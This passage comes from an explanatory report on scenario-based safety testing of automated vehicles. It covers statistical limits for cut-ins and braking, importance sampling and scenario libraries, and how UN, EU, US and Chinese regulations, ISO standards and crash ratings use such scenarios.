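share of excesses greater than z = (1 + γ × z / β)^(−1/γ)

The data determine the shape γ and the scale β. For lead-vehicle deceleration, the threshold was 1.18 m/s², which drivers exceeded about twice an hour, or 20 times in ten hours. If only one event in ten hours may exceed the limit, that is about 5 per cent of these events, which puts the limit at 2.34 m/s².

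The two methods gave the following limits.

| | Bell curves, once in 10 hours | Bell curves, once in 100 hours | Extreme values, once in 10 hours | Extreme values, once in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap in a cut-in | 3.1 m | 0.9 m | – | – |
| Lowest speed of a vehicle cutting in, as a share of ego speed | 70% | 10% | 81% | 42% |
| Hardest average braking by the lead vehicle | 3.0 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |
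| Lowest speed of a slower vehicle ahead, as a share of ego speed | 50% | 13% | 62% | 27% |

For an ego vehicle at 120 km/h, the once-in-100-hours limit for a vehicle cutting in is 12 km/h by one method and 50 km/h by the other. The limits differ partly because the extreme-value method limits only one parameter and counts every value of the others as foreseeable. The bell-curve limits are also imprecise here because they lie beyond the most extreme recorded events, so they depend heavily on the chosen curve shape. The study had only 63 hours of data, although its own rule requires 100.

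A stationary vehicle ahead would not count as foreseeable under any of these limits, because its speed is 0 per cent of the ego vehicle's. Yet drivers meet stopped cars on motorways, and the regulation requires the system to stop for them. Statistics from a small dataset therefore cannot replace a rule based on known hazards.

The data also have to match the roads where the system will operate. The 63 hours came from 20 experienced drivers who each drove the same 50 km route six times, by day and in good weather. National differences may also matter. Zlocki, Konig and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Scenarios Parameterization for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, compared cut-ins and decelerations on Japanese and German motorways. *Comparison of Japanese and German data for internationally harmonized automated driving safety* (2022) considers which parts of a standard should vary between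 countries.

For approval simulations under Regulation No. 157, JAMA recommends much rounder ranges:

| | Cut-in | Cut-out |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed | 20–60 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Speed of the vehicle changing lanes | Up to 40 km/h slower | Same as the ego vehicle |
| Distance | Up to 60 m from the ego vehicle to the intruder | Up to 100 m from the lead vehicle to a stationary vehicle |
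| Sideways speed | Up to 3 m/s | Up to 3 m/s |

If the system's maximum speed is not 60 km/h, that maximum replaces the 60 km/h value. JAMA presents these values as a baseline for manufacturers to adapt, and does not derive them from its statistical method. At least the sideways speed is well beyond ordinary traffic, since the highest JAMA reports from its recorded cut-ins is 1.8 m/s.

### Combinations that never occur

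When each parameter has its own separate limits, some combinations of allowed values may not occur in real traffic. JAMA's cut-in ranges allow an ego speed of 20 km/h and a speed difference of 40 km/h, but together these would mean that the other car was reversing at 20 km/h. JAMA tells testers to leave out physically impossible combinations like this one.

De Gelder and Op den Camp's once-in-ten-hours range also allows extremely unlikely combinations, such as a gap of 3.1 m, an ego speed of 180 km/h and an intruder at 70 per cent of that speed, which give a time to collision of 0.2 seconds. Their recordings mix town streets, rural roads and motorways, so the short gaps may well come from slow traffic and the high speeds from fast traffic. The box ignores that connection, although the bell curves include it. Different boxes can also satisfy the same value of ε, so a tester could combine a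 smaller gap with a lower maximum speed.

Assuming that parameters are independent can exaggerate how often dangerous combinations occur. Suppose 10 per cent of cut-ins have a very short gap and 10 per cent have a high closing speed. If the two were independent, 1 per cent of cut-ins would have both. But if drivers leave more room when they are much slower than the car behind, the true figure might be 0.01 per cent, making the estimate 100 times too high.

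JAMA found that the largest speed difference depends on the ego vehicle's speed, that speed difference and gap are correlated, and that sideways speed is only weakly related to the other parameters. Its method therefore estimates how often each combination of speed difference and gap occurs and multiplies that by the frequency of each sideways speed. Estimating all the parameters jointly would be more accurate in principle but would need far more data, because the number of combinations grows with each parameter.

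### Why random tests are mostly easy

If testers drew cut-ins at random in proportion to how often they occur, the share that ended in a crash would estimate the crash rate, but most of the tests would be easy. Shi, Zhao and colleagues, in *Construction Test Set and Risk Assessment of Cut-in Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, generated 1,000 test cases from 64 cut-ins recorded on congested Chinese motorways, and only 5.3 per cent were risky. The main cause of risk was the speed difference, especially when the other vehicle was 23 per cent slower than the automated one.

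Crashes were rare when De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated 10,000 random cases of each of three scenarios with a model of an attentive driver. The simulated driver crashed 24 times in cut-ins, nine times when the lead vehicle decelerated and never when approaching a slower vehicle.

Importance sampling deliberately tests difficult cases more often and then corrects for having done so. It estimates the crash rate as

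crash rate ≈ (1 / n) × sum of crash_i × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

where n is the number of tests and crash_i is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The probability of scenario x_i is p(x_i) in real traffic and q(x_i) in the test programme. A scenario that is 500 times as common in the tests as on the road therefore counts only one five-hundredth as much.

For example, suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is hard, and a system crashes in 20 per cent of hard cut-ins and never in easy ones. Its true crash rate is one in 5,000. In 10,000 random tests, it would meet about ten hard cut-ins and crash twice. If half the tests are hard instead, 100 tests contain about 50 hard cut-ins and ten crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would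 need about 480,000 random tests, but about 860 tests if half of them were hard.

De Gelder and Op den Camp built their test programme around the random runs with the lowest time to collision. For cut-ins, this gave an estimated crash rate of 2.1 in 1,000, close to the 2.4 from random sampling, with a standard error about one-seventh as large. For slower vehicles ahead, the estimate was 2.6 crashes in a million, but the standard error was nearly as large.

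The method depends on knowing where the hard cases are. If the system in the example crashed in a single "easy" cut-in, that crash would have a weight of about 2. In a programme of 100 tests, it would add 0.02 to the estimate, a hundred times the original crash rate. The estimate is correct on average, but the result from any one small programme can be far off.

That is a serious problem on a test track, where there may be time for only a few runs. In *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore choose a fixed set of perhaps five or ten cut-ins instead of drawing them at random. Each represents the cut-ins most similar to it and is weighted by their combined frequency in real traffic. In their experiments, this gave smaller errors than the usual methods. However, their guarantee on the size of the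 error holds only if the tested vehicle behaves like one of the driving models used to choose the set.

### A library of critical cut-ins

In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020) applied importance sampling to 414,770 cut-ins recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The recordings came from 98 cars with equipment that measured the distance to the vehicle ahead and to the lane markings ten times a second. The most common cut-ins were harmless, with a gap of around 14 m and almost no speed difference.

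Feng and colleagues described each cut-in by two numbers, the gap and the speed difference when the other vehicle crossed the lane marking. They divided gaps of up to 90 m into steps of 2 m, and speed differences into steps of 0.4 m/s, from closing at 20 m/s to drawing apart at 10 m/s. This gave 45 × 76 = 3,420 scenarios, with an average of 121 recorded events each. Adding 30 values for sideways speed and ten for ego speed would give more than a million scenarios, over twice the number of recorded events.

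They then scored each scenario:

criticality = frequency in real traffic × probability that a stand-in vehicle crashes

The stand-in was a simple mathematical model of a human driver that could brake at no more than 4 m/s². A scenario entered the library if its criticality, after scaling, exceeded 1/3,420, the value each scenario would have if all 3,420 in the grid were equally critical. Because criticality also depends on how often a scenario occurs, a very dangerous cut-in that almost never happens can rank below a less extreme one that happens every day. The library contained 342 scenarios, 10 per cent of the grid.

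Ninety per cent of the tests came from the library, in proportion to criticality, and the other 10 per cent from the rest of the grid. The second group is meant to catch failures that the stand-in did not predict.

The library assumes that the vehicle under test has trouble with roughly the same cut-ins as the stand-in. If the two differ, the library leaves out some cut-ins that are dangerous for the real system and includes others that are easy for it. For example, a stand-in that is always given the other car's position cannot reveal cut-ins that are hard for a radar to detect. The method also assumes that the intruder keeps a constant speed, so it leaves out drivers who brake after changing lanes.

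The choice of stand-in made a large difference. With another driver model, the same recordings and grid had produced a library of only 184 scenarios in the 2019 study. The vehicle under test was itself a simulation, with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking:

| | Margin of error | Random tests needed | Tests needed with the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, 184 scenarios | 30% | 96,300 | 51 |
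| 2020, 342 scenarios | 20% | 190,000 | 2,090 |

At a 30 per cent margin, the larger library would have needed about 930 tests, still about 18 times as many as the smaller one. Feng and colleagues chose a less suitable stand-in to show the effect of a mismatch.

They then reduced the problem by correcting the stand-in during testing. After 50 initial tests, an algorithm chose the next 50 cut-ins one at a time, each time selecting the one expected to reveal most about how the stand-in differed from the tested vehicle. The revised library then needed only 21 more tests to reach the 20 per cent margin, for a total of 121. The disadvantage for a regulator is that each system would take a different set of tests, and a software update could require a new set.

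### Testing near the boundary

For approval simulations, the 2026 edition of JAMA's framework takes a simpler approach, concentrating on the boundary between cut-ins that the reference driver can avoid and those it cannot. For each pair of speeds, testers run the cut-in at the boundary gap and at gaps 1 m and 2 m longer, varying the sideways speed in steps of 0.1 m/s. At gaps 10 m and 30 m longer than the boundary gap, they use steps of 0.5 m/s. At a gap 5 m shorter, where the reference driver could not avoid a collision, they check only that the system keeps trying to avoid one.

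With sideways speeds of up to 3 m/s, this takes 108 runs for each pair of speeds. Testing every metre up to 60 m at each sideways speed would take 1,800 runs. Unlike importance sampling, the method gives no crash rate. It could also miss a system that handles the boundary well but fails at a longer gap that falls between the sampled points, perhaps because the system switches targets too late.

The boundary itself depends on measurements of drivers and traffic. JAMA gives these origins for the values in performance model 1:

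| Value | Origin |
|---|---|
| Wandering zone of 0.375 m | Half of 0.75 m, the median width over which vehicles weave within their lane |
| Risk perception time of 0.4 s | Simulator experiment with 20 ordinary drivers |
| Delay of 0.75 s | Value commonly used by Japanese police and courts |
| Braking of 0.774 g | Tests of 183 drivers with safe-driving training |

Some of these values were chosen from several measurements. Ordinary drivers braked at only 0.689 g in the same tests, so the model represents a trained driver. In the simulator, drivers needed about 0.8 seconds to recognise the danger in their first cut-in and 0.4 seconds in their second. JAMA chose the shorter time to represent an attentive driver, but a driver who has just experienced one staged cut-in may also be expecting another. In the earlier example at 120 km/h, using 0.8 seconds would raise the smallest starting gap at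 which the driver can avoid a collision from 28.3 to 32.7 m.

### Scenarios generated by AI

A grid works for a cut-in described by two numbers, but not for a driver who changes speed repeatedly. Feng and colleagues also studied a lead vehicle whose acceleration could change every second for 30 seconds, which gave at least 10⁴⁹ possible scenarios. They used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to find the sequences most likely to matter. In one dangerous situation, the method most often selected braking at 3.4 m/s² rather than the maximum of 4 m/s², because it also accounted for how often real drivers brake that hard. It needed 50 tests, compared with nearly 19 million for random testing.

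Generative AI can produce complete movements without a fixed list of parameters. *SceGAN* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), an early example, uses deep learning to generate motorway cut-ins. Learned traffic simulators go further by predicting how every vehicle will move next, so the other drivers can respond to the ego vehicle, unlike in a replayed recording.

Language models can turn a written description, such as "a van cuts in and then brakes", into a file that a simulator can run. World models, which learn to predict how a scene develops, can generate camera images as well as movements, so testers can also use them to test detection. Both make it easier to produce varied scenarios. But a language model's choice of an 8 m gap is not a reliable guide to how often that gap occurs, and a tester needs that frequency to calculate a crash rate from the result.

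The cut-ins that a model generates can each look natural even if the set as a whole is unrealistic, for example because close cut-ins are twice as common as on real roads. Researchers can check the set by comparing its combinations of gap, closing speed and sideways speed with those in recordings that the model was not trained on. This comparison works best for common cut-ins. If a dangerous combination occurs once in 10,000 cut-ins, a dataset of about 3,000, such as highD, will probably contain no examples of it.

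Some generators search for crashes by rewarding the other vehicle for causing one. They can expose faults quickly, but they may also produce cut-ins that no driver could avoid or that no real driver would perform. A reference driver model can filter out the unavoidable cut-ins, but identifying the unrealistic ones still requires a comparison with real traffic. In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues generate values beyond those recorded and measure how well the resulting set represents real driving. Lüttner, Neis and colleagues (2025) also start from recordings in *From Real-World Traffic Data to Relevant Critical Scenarios*.

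## Which regulations and safety ratings use these scenarios?

UN Regulation No. 157 uses the scenarios most directly. It requires track tests with a blocked lane, a cut-in and an obstacle revealed when another vehicle changes lanes. Emergency-braking rules mainly require tests with stationary and slower-moving targets. The newest UN rules for automated driving contain few fixed tests. Instead, the manufacturer must argue that its system is safe, and an assessor must check the argument.

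| Rule | Applies to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping on motorways | In force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in certain uses | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Driver assistance | In force |
| UN Regulation No. 152 | Emergency braking in cars and vans | In force |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | ADS in general | Approved in June 2026, not yet in force |
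| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | ADS in general | Established, but needs national adoption |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | ADS | Due to apply from July 2027 |
| China's GB 47955-2026 | Driver assistance | Issued in 2026 |
| US Standard No. 127 | Emergency braking in cars and light trucks | Issued in 2024, with compliance due from September 2029 |

### The track tests for automated lane keeping

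Annex 5 of the United Nations regulation lists the tests that an approval authority must carry out or witness. Three of these tests cover the cut-in, cut-out and stationary-target scenarios, and another uses a braking lead vehicle.

| Test | Minimum variations | What the system must show |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked lane | Stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian; blocked lane; target partly in the lane; several obstacles in a row; curved road; pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h | It avoids a collision up to its declared maximum speed, or up to 60 km/h for the crossing pedestrian |
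| Cut-in | Different gaps, closing speeds and TTCs; intruder at constant speed, accelerating and braking; different sideways speeds and accelerations; car and motorcycle | It avoids a collision up to a certain level of difficulty |
| Obstacle exposed by a lane change | Car, motorcycle, pedestrian and blocked lane, each centred in the lane; several obstacles in a row | It avoids a collision after the lead vehicle has swerved |

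Testers need a motorcycle for the cut-in only if a standardised target is available that makes the test safe.

The annex specifies few test speeds and no gaps between vehicles for these scenarios. The manufacturer declares the limits within which its system works, such as its maximum speed and the sharpest curve it can handle. The authority then chooses the combinations to test and records them so that others can repeat the runs. The annex describes this arrangement as temporary, until countries agree on more specific provisions. The authority's freedom to choose makes it hard for a manufacturer to tune a system to a known list, but two authorities can test the same system at quite different levels of difficulty.

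The pass criteria come from the regulation's general requirements, which apply to any combination of values within the system's limits. For a stationary target, the vehicle has to stop in time. For a cut-in, the authority can use the formula based on TTC. The regulation has no such formula for a cut-out. It requires the system to minimise the risk from a "suddenly appearing obstacle" and to avoid one in a test, but it does not specify how late the lead vehicle may swerve. The authority therefore needs a reference driver, such as performance model 1, to decide which late swerves still make a fair test.

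Testers may use an ordinary mass-produced vehicle as the target, or a soft target that looks like a vehicle to the sensors. They may also use robotic vehicles that represent road users with a weak radar echo, such as very small cars or cars with plastic bodywork. The choice of target can affect the result, as the Toyota trial suggested, so the approval documents must identify it precisely.

A manufacturer may use simulation to support its safety concept, especially for situations that are difficult to stage on a track or a road. The manufacturer must then show that the simulation is valid for the scenario in question and that its results match physical tests. Even then, the regulation does not allow simulation to replace the required track and road tests. The documentary option for unavoidable collisions, described earlier, is a narrow exception.

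The road test follows once the system has passed on the track. It must include a lead vehicle that speeds up and slows down, a heavy vehicle ahead, and a vehicle that merges from an entry lane. The route must cover free-flowing, lightly congested and heavily congested traffic if the system is meant to work in all three. Testers cannot arrange a close cut-in with drivers who do not know about the test, so this part shows how the system handles the traffic it happens to meet. Under the regulation, testers must also change the car's appearance as little as possible, because other drivers may behave differently around a test vehicle. The smaller gaps that drivers left ahead of Waymo's cars suggest that this precaution is sensible.

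The original regulation allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place when the driver does not take over. The tests are only part of the approval. The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety concept and uses tests to check particular points the audit raises. The manufacturer must monitor crashes after the cars go on sale and report critical incidents.

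### EU rules for fully automated vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is a separate EU regulation for vehicles that need no driver while the system is active. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a set area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. It leaves automated lane keeping to UN Regulation No. 157.

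The regulation relies heavily on scenarios and, unlike the UN track annex, sets scenario parameters that both manufacturers and authorities must use. It sorts scenarios into three groups. Nominal scenarios are ordinary, non-critical interactions with other traffic. Critical scenarios involve rare or unexpected conditions that call for an emergency response, such as glare, heavy rain or dangerous moves by other drivers. Failure scenarios involve a fault in the vehicle or its driving system. A cut-in would normally be critical if the gap is short and nominal if it is long.

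Because these vehicles also drive in towns, the regulation also defines TTC for crossing paths, as the distance to the other road user's line of movement divided by the vehicle's own speed. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h that is 20 m from a pedestrian's line of movement has a TTC of 2.4 seconds, however fast the pedestrian walks.

The regulation also sets an overall standard, under which a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. A system could meet that standard on average and still handle one scenario badly, so the scenario requirements are a separate check. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) describes a short list of "essential" scenarios as one element of the European and UN approach, alongside feedback from vehicles in use and methods for generating many more scenarios.

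Until 2026, EU law capped registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle at 1,500 a year. In March 2026 the Commission began to lift this limit, starting with valet parking, and added tests for valet parking in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). A car that parks itself may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. This requirement replaces the more limited duties that apply to other fully automated vehicles.

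A duty without exceptions is more realistic at parking speed than on a motorway, where it would be impossible to meet. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car stops in about 10 m from 30 km/h and in about 2 m from 10 km/h. If a pedestrian could step out from behind a pillar 3 m ahead, the car would have to pass the pillar at no more than about 13 km/h to stop in time. The rule therefore gives the manufacturer a reason to make the car slow down wherever something might be hidden. The motorway cut-out test does this only indirectly, through headway.

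In the stationary test, testers place an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve, near the top and bottom of ramps and in the middle of a parking space. The car has to stop, then continue once they remove the object. Other tests use moving objects that cross the car's path, including ones that are out of view at first. The approval authority sets the pass criteria.

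The weak point of these tests is that the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and respond to. A system that fails to detect a crawling child could therefore be tested with a larger dummy. The system must still avoid all collisions, including with a crawling child, but an authority that wants evidence that it does has to question the manufacturer's choice or ask for additional tests.

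### Driver assistance and emergency braking

UN Regulation No. 171 has governed driver assistance since 22 September 2024, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. It combines validation of the system before approval with monitoring in operation.

Emergency braking intervenes only when a crash is imminent. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers these systems, sets its test requirements in fixed tables instead of letting the authority pick the values. In the test with a stationary car, a passenger car must avoid the collision from speeds of up to 40 km/h. At 60 km/h it may still hit the target at up to 35 km/h, so it must remove about two-thirds of its kinetic energy before impact. An automated lane keeping system would have to avoid the collision at 60 km/h.

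Regulation No. 152 sets out its tests in fixed tables, which makes them easy to list. For *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026), researchers gave a language model passages from the regulation and asked it to write every test case for three scenario families: a stationary car, a moving car and a pedestrian. They told the model to cover the whole speed range in the tables because the testing body may choose any speed within it. The same request would make less sense for the cut-in tests in Regulation No. 157, which specifies the parameters but lets the authority choose their values.

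The American standard for emergency braking is stricter on stationary cars. NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 in 2024, and it requires the test car to avoid any contact with the vehicle ahead:

| Vehicle ahead | Test car's speed if the driver does not brake | Test car's speed if the driver brakes, but not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
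| Braking at 0.3–0.5 g, from the same speed as the test car | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

In the last test the gap is between 12 and 40 m at the start. The standard contains no cut-in and no cut-out.

It tests for needless braking more strictly than the UN rules for automated lane keeping. The car drives over a steel plate in one test and between two parked cars in another. In both, the system may add no more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of braking. The limit in the UN test is 5 m/s².

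Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply with the standard as issued. The requirements could still change before then, because NHTSA was still pursuing regulatory relief for carmakers in the first half of 2026, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

China, by contrast, has written a mandatory national standard for driver assistance itself, GB 47955-2026. An executive of Voyah had called for such standards after Dongchedi's motorway tests in 2025.

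### Have the new UN rules entered into force?

Regulation No. 185 was not in force in early December 2026. In June, UN News expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object. If no more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object, the regulation is adopted and enters into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027 at the earliest.

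The companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has a different legal effect. UN delegates adopted it on 24 June 2026 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A vote is enough to establish such a regulation, but the regulation does not bind carmakers directly. Each country in the agreement is then expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A country that decides it cannot do so must give its reasons in writing.

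There are two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. Under the agreement behind Regulation No. 185, an authority approves a vehicle type and other member countries recognise the approval. The United States belongs only to the agreement behind the global regulation, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The United States currently has no federal scenario test for an ADS. From July 2026 to July 2027, NHTSA is collecting comments on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on driving competence, safety cases and testing (agency presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

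China's standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, is due to apply from July 2027. China's delegate told a UN working party in January 2026 that the corresponding national rule built on the draft global regulation and added more detailed provisions, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers selling in both China and Europe may therefore be able to reuse much of their evidence, but would have to check the Chinese additions separately.

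### From fixed tests to a safety case

The new UN texts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, described them this way in March 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Regulation No. 157 already requires an audit and incident reports, so the change is one of degree.

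A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. For cut-ins on a motorway, a manufacturer might claim that its system avoids every collision that a careful driver would avoid. The manufacturer could use recorded traffic to show which cut-ins are foreseeable, simulate thousands of them, and repeat some on a track to show that the simulation is accurate. The assessor then looks for gaps in the argument and picks some cut-ins for confirmatory tests. After approval, crashes and near misses on the road show whether the claim was right.

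This method still uses scenarios, but as evidence and no longer as a fixed test. The guidance being written for the two regulations deals separately with driving in nominal, critical and failure situations, much like the EU regulation. An annex to Regulation No. 185 lists ways other road users may behave. According to the record of a May 2026 session, the annex describes animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists. One participant, Sentient Futures, wanted animals to count formally as road users, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the question.

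The hardest part of a safety case is showing that the chosen scenarios cover enough. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills required, the type of scenario and the rules of the road, and adds that none is sufficient alone. For example, ten thousand simulated cut-ins on a straight, dry motorway would cover one type of scenario thoroughly but provide little evidence about cut-ins on a wet bend.

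The assessor has more freedom than under Regulation No. 157. Another proposal for the guidance, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, lets the confirmatory tests depend on the system, its intended operating conditions and the claims in its safety case. Assessors may test inside, at the edge of or outside those conditions. They may also use simulation if the tool is capable of simulating the test, so it is important to describe the tool's limits. A June 2026 amendment to the draft global regulation proposed that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs).

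The new regulations also keep the "competent and careful" driver, but define it more loosely than Regulation No. 157, which provides two simulated drivers. Under a July 2026 proposal, the careful driver would be a general point of comparison, and manufacturers would be asked to explain how they define and apply it, taking national differences into account. A manufacturer could choose a better model than performance model 1, but it could also choose a lenient one, and the assessor would have to notice the leniency.

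This flexibility suits systems that drive in many different places, because no short list of tests could cover them adequately. But results are harder to compare when every system faces different tests, and they depend heavily on the assessor's skill. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper on inconsistencies in Regulation No. 185, including requirements with no matching assessment provisions and vice versa.

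The guidance is meant to make authorities apply the rules similarly, but it is not final either. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption. If Regulation No. 185 enters into force in January, manufacturers may be able to apply for approval for a few weeks without agreed guidance.

### What monitoring could add

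Monitoring needs measures that reveal danger before many people are hurt. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of such measures on the American SHRP2 recordings, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and TTC scored 0.832.

The score, the area under the curve, is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen sample of normal driving. A measure no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. TTC may have scored slightly lower because it misses tailgating when both vehicles travel at the same speed.

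Even a measure that scores well can produce many false alarms, because crashes are so rare. Suppose a measure flags 80 per cent of crashes and only 10 per cent of normal trips, and one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash. Among a million trips, it would flag eight crashes and about 100,000 harmless trips. Such a measure is better suited to tracking changes in a whole fleet's safety than to identifying the individual cut-ins that a system handled badly.

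A second phase of work on the two regulations is to produce draft amendments by January 2029. One topic is what Japan calls end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting sensor data to deciding how to drive. Japan's paper lists difficulty in reproducing results among the concerns. If a system responds differently to two nearly identical cut-ins, one successful track run is weak evidence, and the assessor needs repeated runs or a different kind of proof. The UN working party also plans provisions in 2027 for exchanging information about scenarios, which could help authorities learn from dangerous situations first recorded in other countries.

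### International standards

ISO standards mostly describe methods, and they are compulsory only where a law refers to them. ISO 34502, the standard for scenario-based evaluation, guides developers in deriving critical scenarios from three kinds of cause: the behaviour of other traffic, such as cut-ins and cut-outs; the limits of the sensors, such as when glare hides a car; and disturbances to the control of the vehicle, such as a gust of wind or a slippery patch. The standard is not an approval test with its own pass mark.

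Developers can turn ISO 34502 into a very large set of tests. *SafePlanner* (2026) derived 32 types of behaviour for other vehicles from the standard and combined them with 80 changes of situation extracted from Baidu's Apollo software. The resulting simulations exposed 520 hazardous behaviours in Apollo's planning software, in 15 categories. This count is a poor guide to how often Apollo would drive dangerously, because the method searches for failures.

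The same study found that the tests exercised about 84 per cent of the software's functions, but only 63 per cent of the possible outcomes at its decision points. Although the tests were built from a broad standard, the outcomes they missed may include responses that the software would need only in unusual traffic.

For its track tests, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping also refers to the ISO 19206 series for soft car, pedestrian and motorcycle targets, which helps different test sites use comparable targets. Auditors are also expected to know two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO/PAS 21448 covers hazards in a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a radar designed to ignore stopped cars to avoid false alarms.

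### Consumer ratings

Ratings have no legal force, but they can test more than the law requires and change faster. From 2026, Euro NCAP divides its assessment of new cars into four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. The safe driving stage includes its tests of vehicle assistance, one of which is a cut-out where the car follows a large vehicle that blocks the view.

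The older settings from 2020 are an example of how easy it is to misinterpret a published value. If the 3-second TTC in Humanetics' overview describes the test car, that car has 75 m to stop from 90 km/h, as in the earlier calculation. If it describes the lead car, a test car following 2 seconds behind has about 130 m when the manoeuvre begins. Readers comparing cut-out results from different tests therefore need to know which vehicle the TTC describes and when the testers measured it.

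Ratings also reflect local traffic. ASEAN NCAP, which rates cars sold in Southeast Asia, has scored motorcyclist protection as a separate category since 2021. A motorcycle that cuts in or is stopped in the lane is a smaller target than a car, so a good result in tests that use only cars as targets would be a poor guide to safety on roads where motorcycles are common.

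## How well do the scenarios represent real traffic?

The scenarios cover the main ways a vehicle on a motorway can run into something ahead. They poorly represent the crashes that automated vehicles now have in cities, where another driver usually hits the automated vehicle. Scenarios can be representative in three senses. The scenario classes can include the situations that cause harm (coverage), each combination of speed and gap can come up in the tests as often as on the road (frequency), and the staged manoeuvres can resemble real ones (realism).

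A test programme can represent real traffic well in some respects and badly in others. Ten thousand cut-ins copied from motorway recordings would have realistic movements and the right frequencies, but might not include any stopped lorries. Adding one staged cut-out that reveals a stopped lorry would fill that gap in coverage, but wouldn't show how often drivers meet one.

### Which crashes fall into the scenario classes

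Crash typologies sort crashes by what the vehicles were doing just before impact. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) defines 36 such scenarios for American cars and light trucks, in nine groups: rear-end, lane change, crossing paths, opposite direction, road departure, control loss, pedestrian, cyclist and animal. Cut-ins, cut-outs and stopped vehicles fit into the rear-end and lane-change groups. The three classes of test scenario cover nothing in the other seven groups except a pedestrian in the lane.

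Recent crash counts give a rough idea of each scenario's share of crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used a human benchmark of 900,509 driver involvements in police-reported crashes between 2021 and 2024 in the parts of Arizona, California and Texas where Waymo operated. It excludes motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

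| Crash type | Human drivers (900,509) | Driverless Waymo cars (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear, all | 31% | 30% |
| – ran into the other vehicle (two-vehicle crashes) | 11% | 3% |
| – hit from behind (two-vehicle crashes) | 11% | 20% |
| T-bone or angle | 29% | 36% |
| Sideswipe | 19% | 14% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist involved | 5% | 8% |
| Other | 16% | 13% |

The table does not directly show what share of involvements match the test scenarios, but it sets limits on that share. In 11 per cent of the human involvements, the driver ran into the rear of another vehicle, which is the outcome that the cut-in, cut-out, stationary-target and deceleration tests are meant to prevent. Adding every other front-to-rear crash, every sideswipe and every collision with a fixed object raises the figure to 54 per cent, which is certainly too high because it includes drivers hit from behind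 and sideswipes with oncoming traffic.

The share also depends on whether one counts crashes or deaths. In the United States in 2024, angle collisions caused about 8,400 deaths, more than any other type of collision between motor vehicles, according to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash*. None of the three classes includes a vehicle crossing from the side.

The lack of junction crashes in the scenarios matters much less on motorways, where traffic rarely crosses. In the insurance institute's study areas, 22 per cent of the human drivers' police-reported crash involvements were on motorways. The omission is therefore a weak objection to using the scenarios for motorway systems, though it is a reason not to judge a city robotaxi by them.

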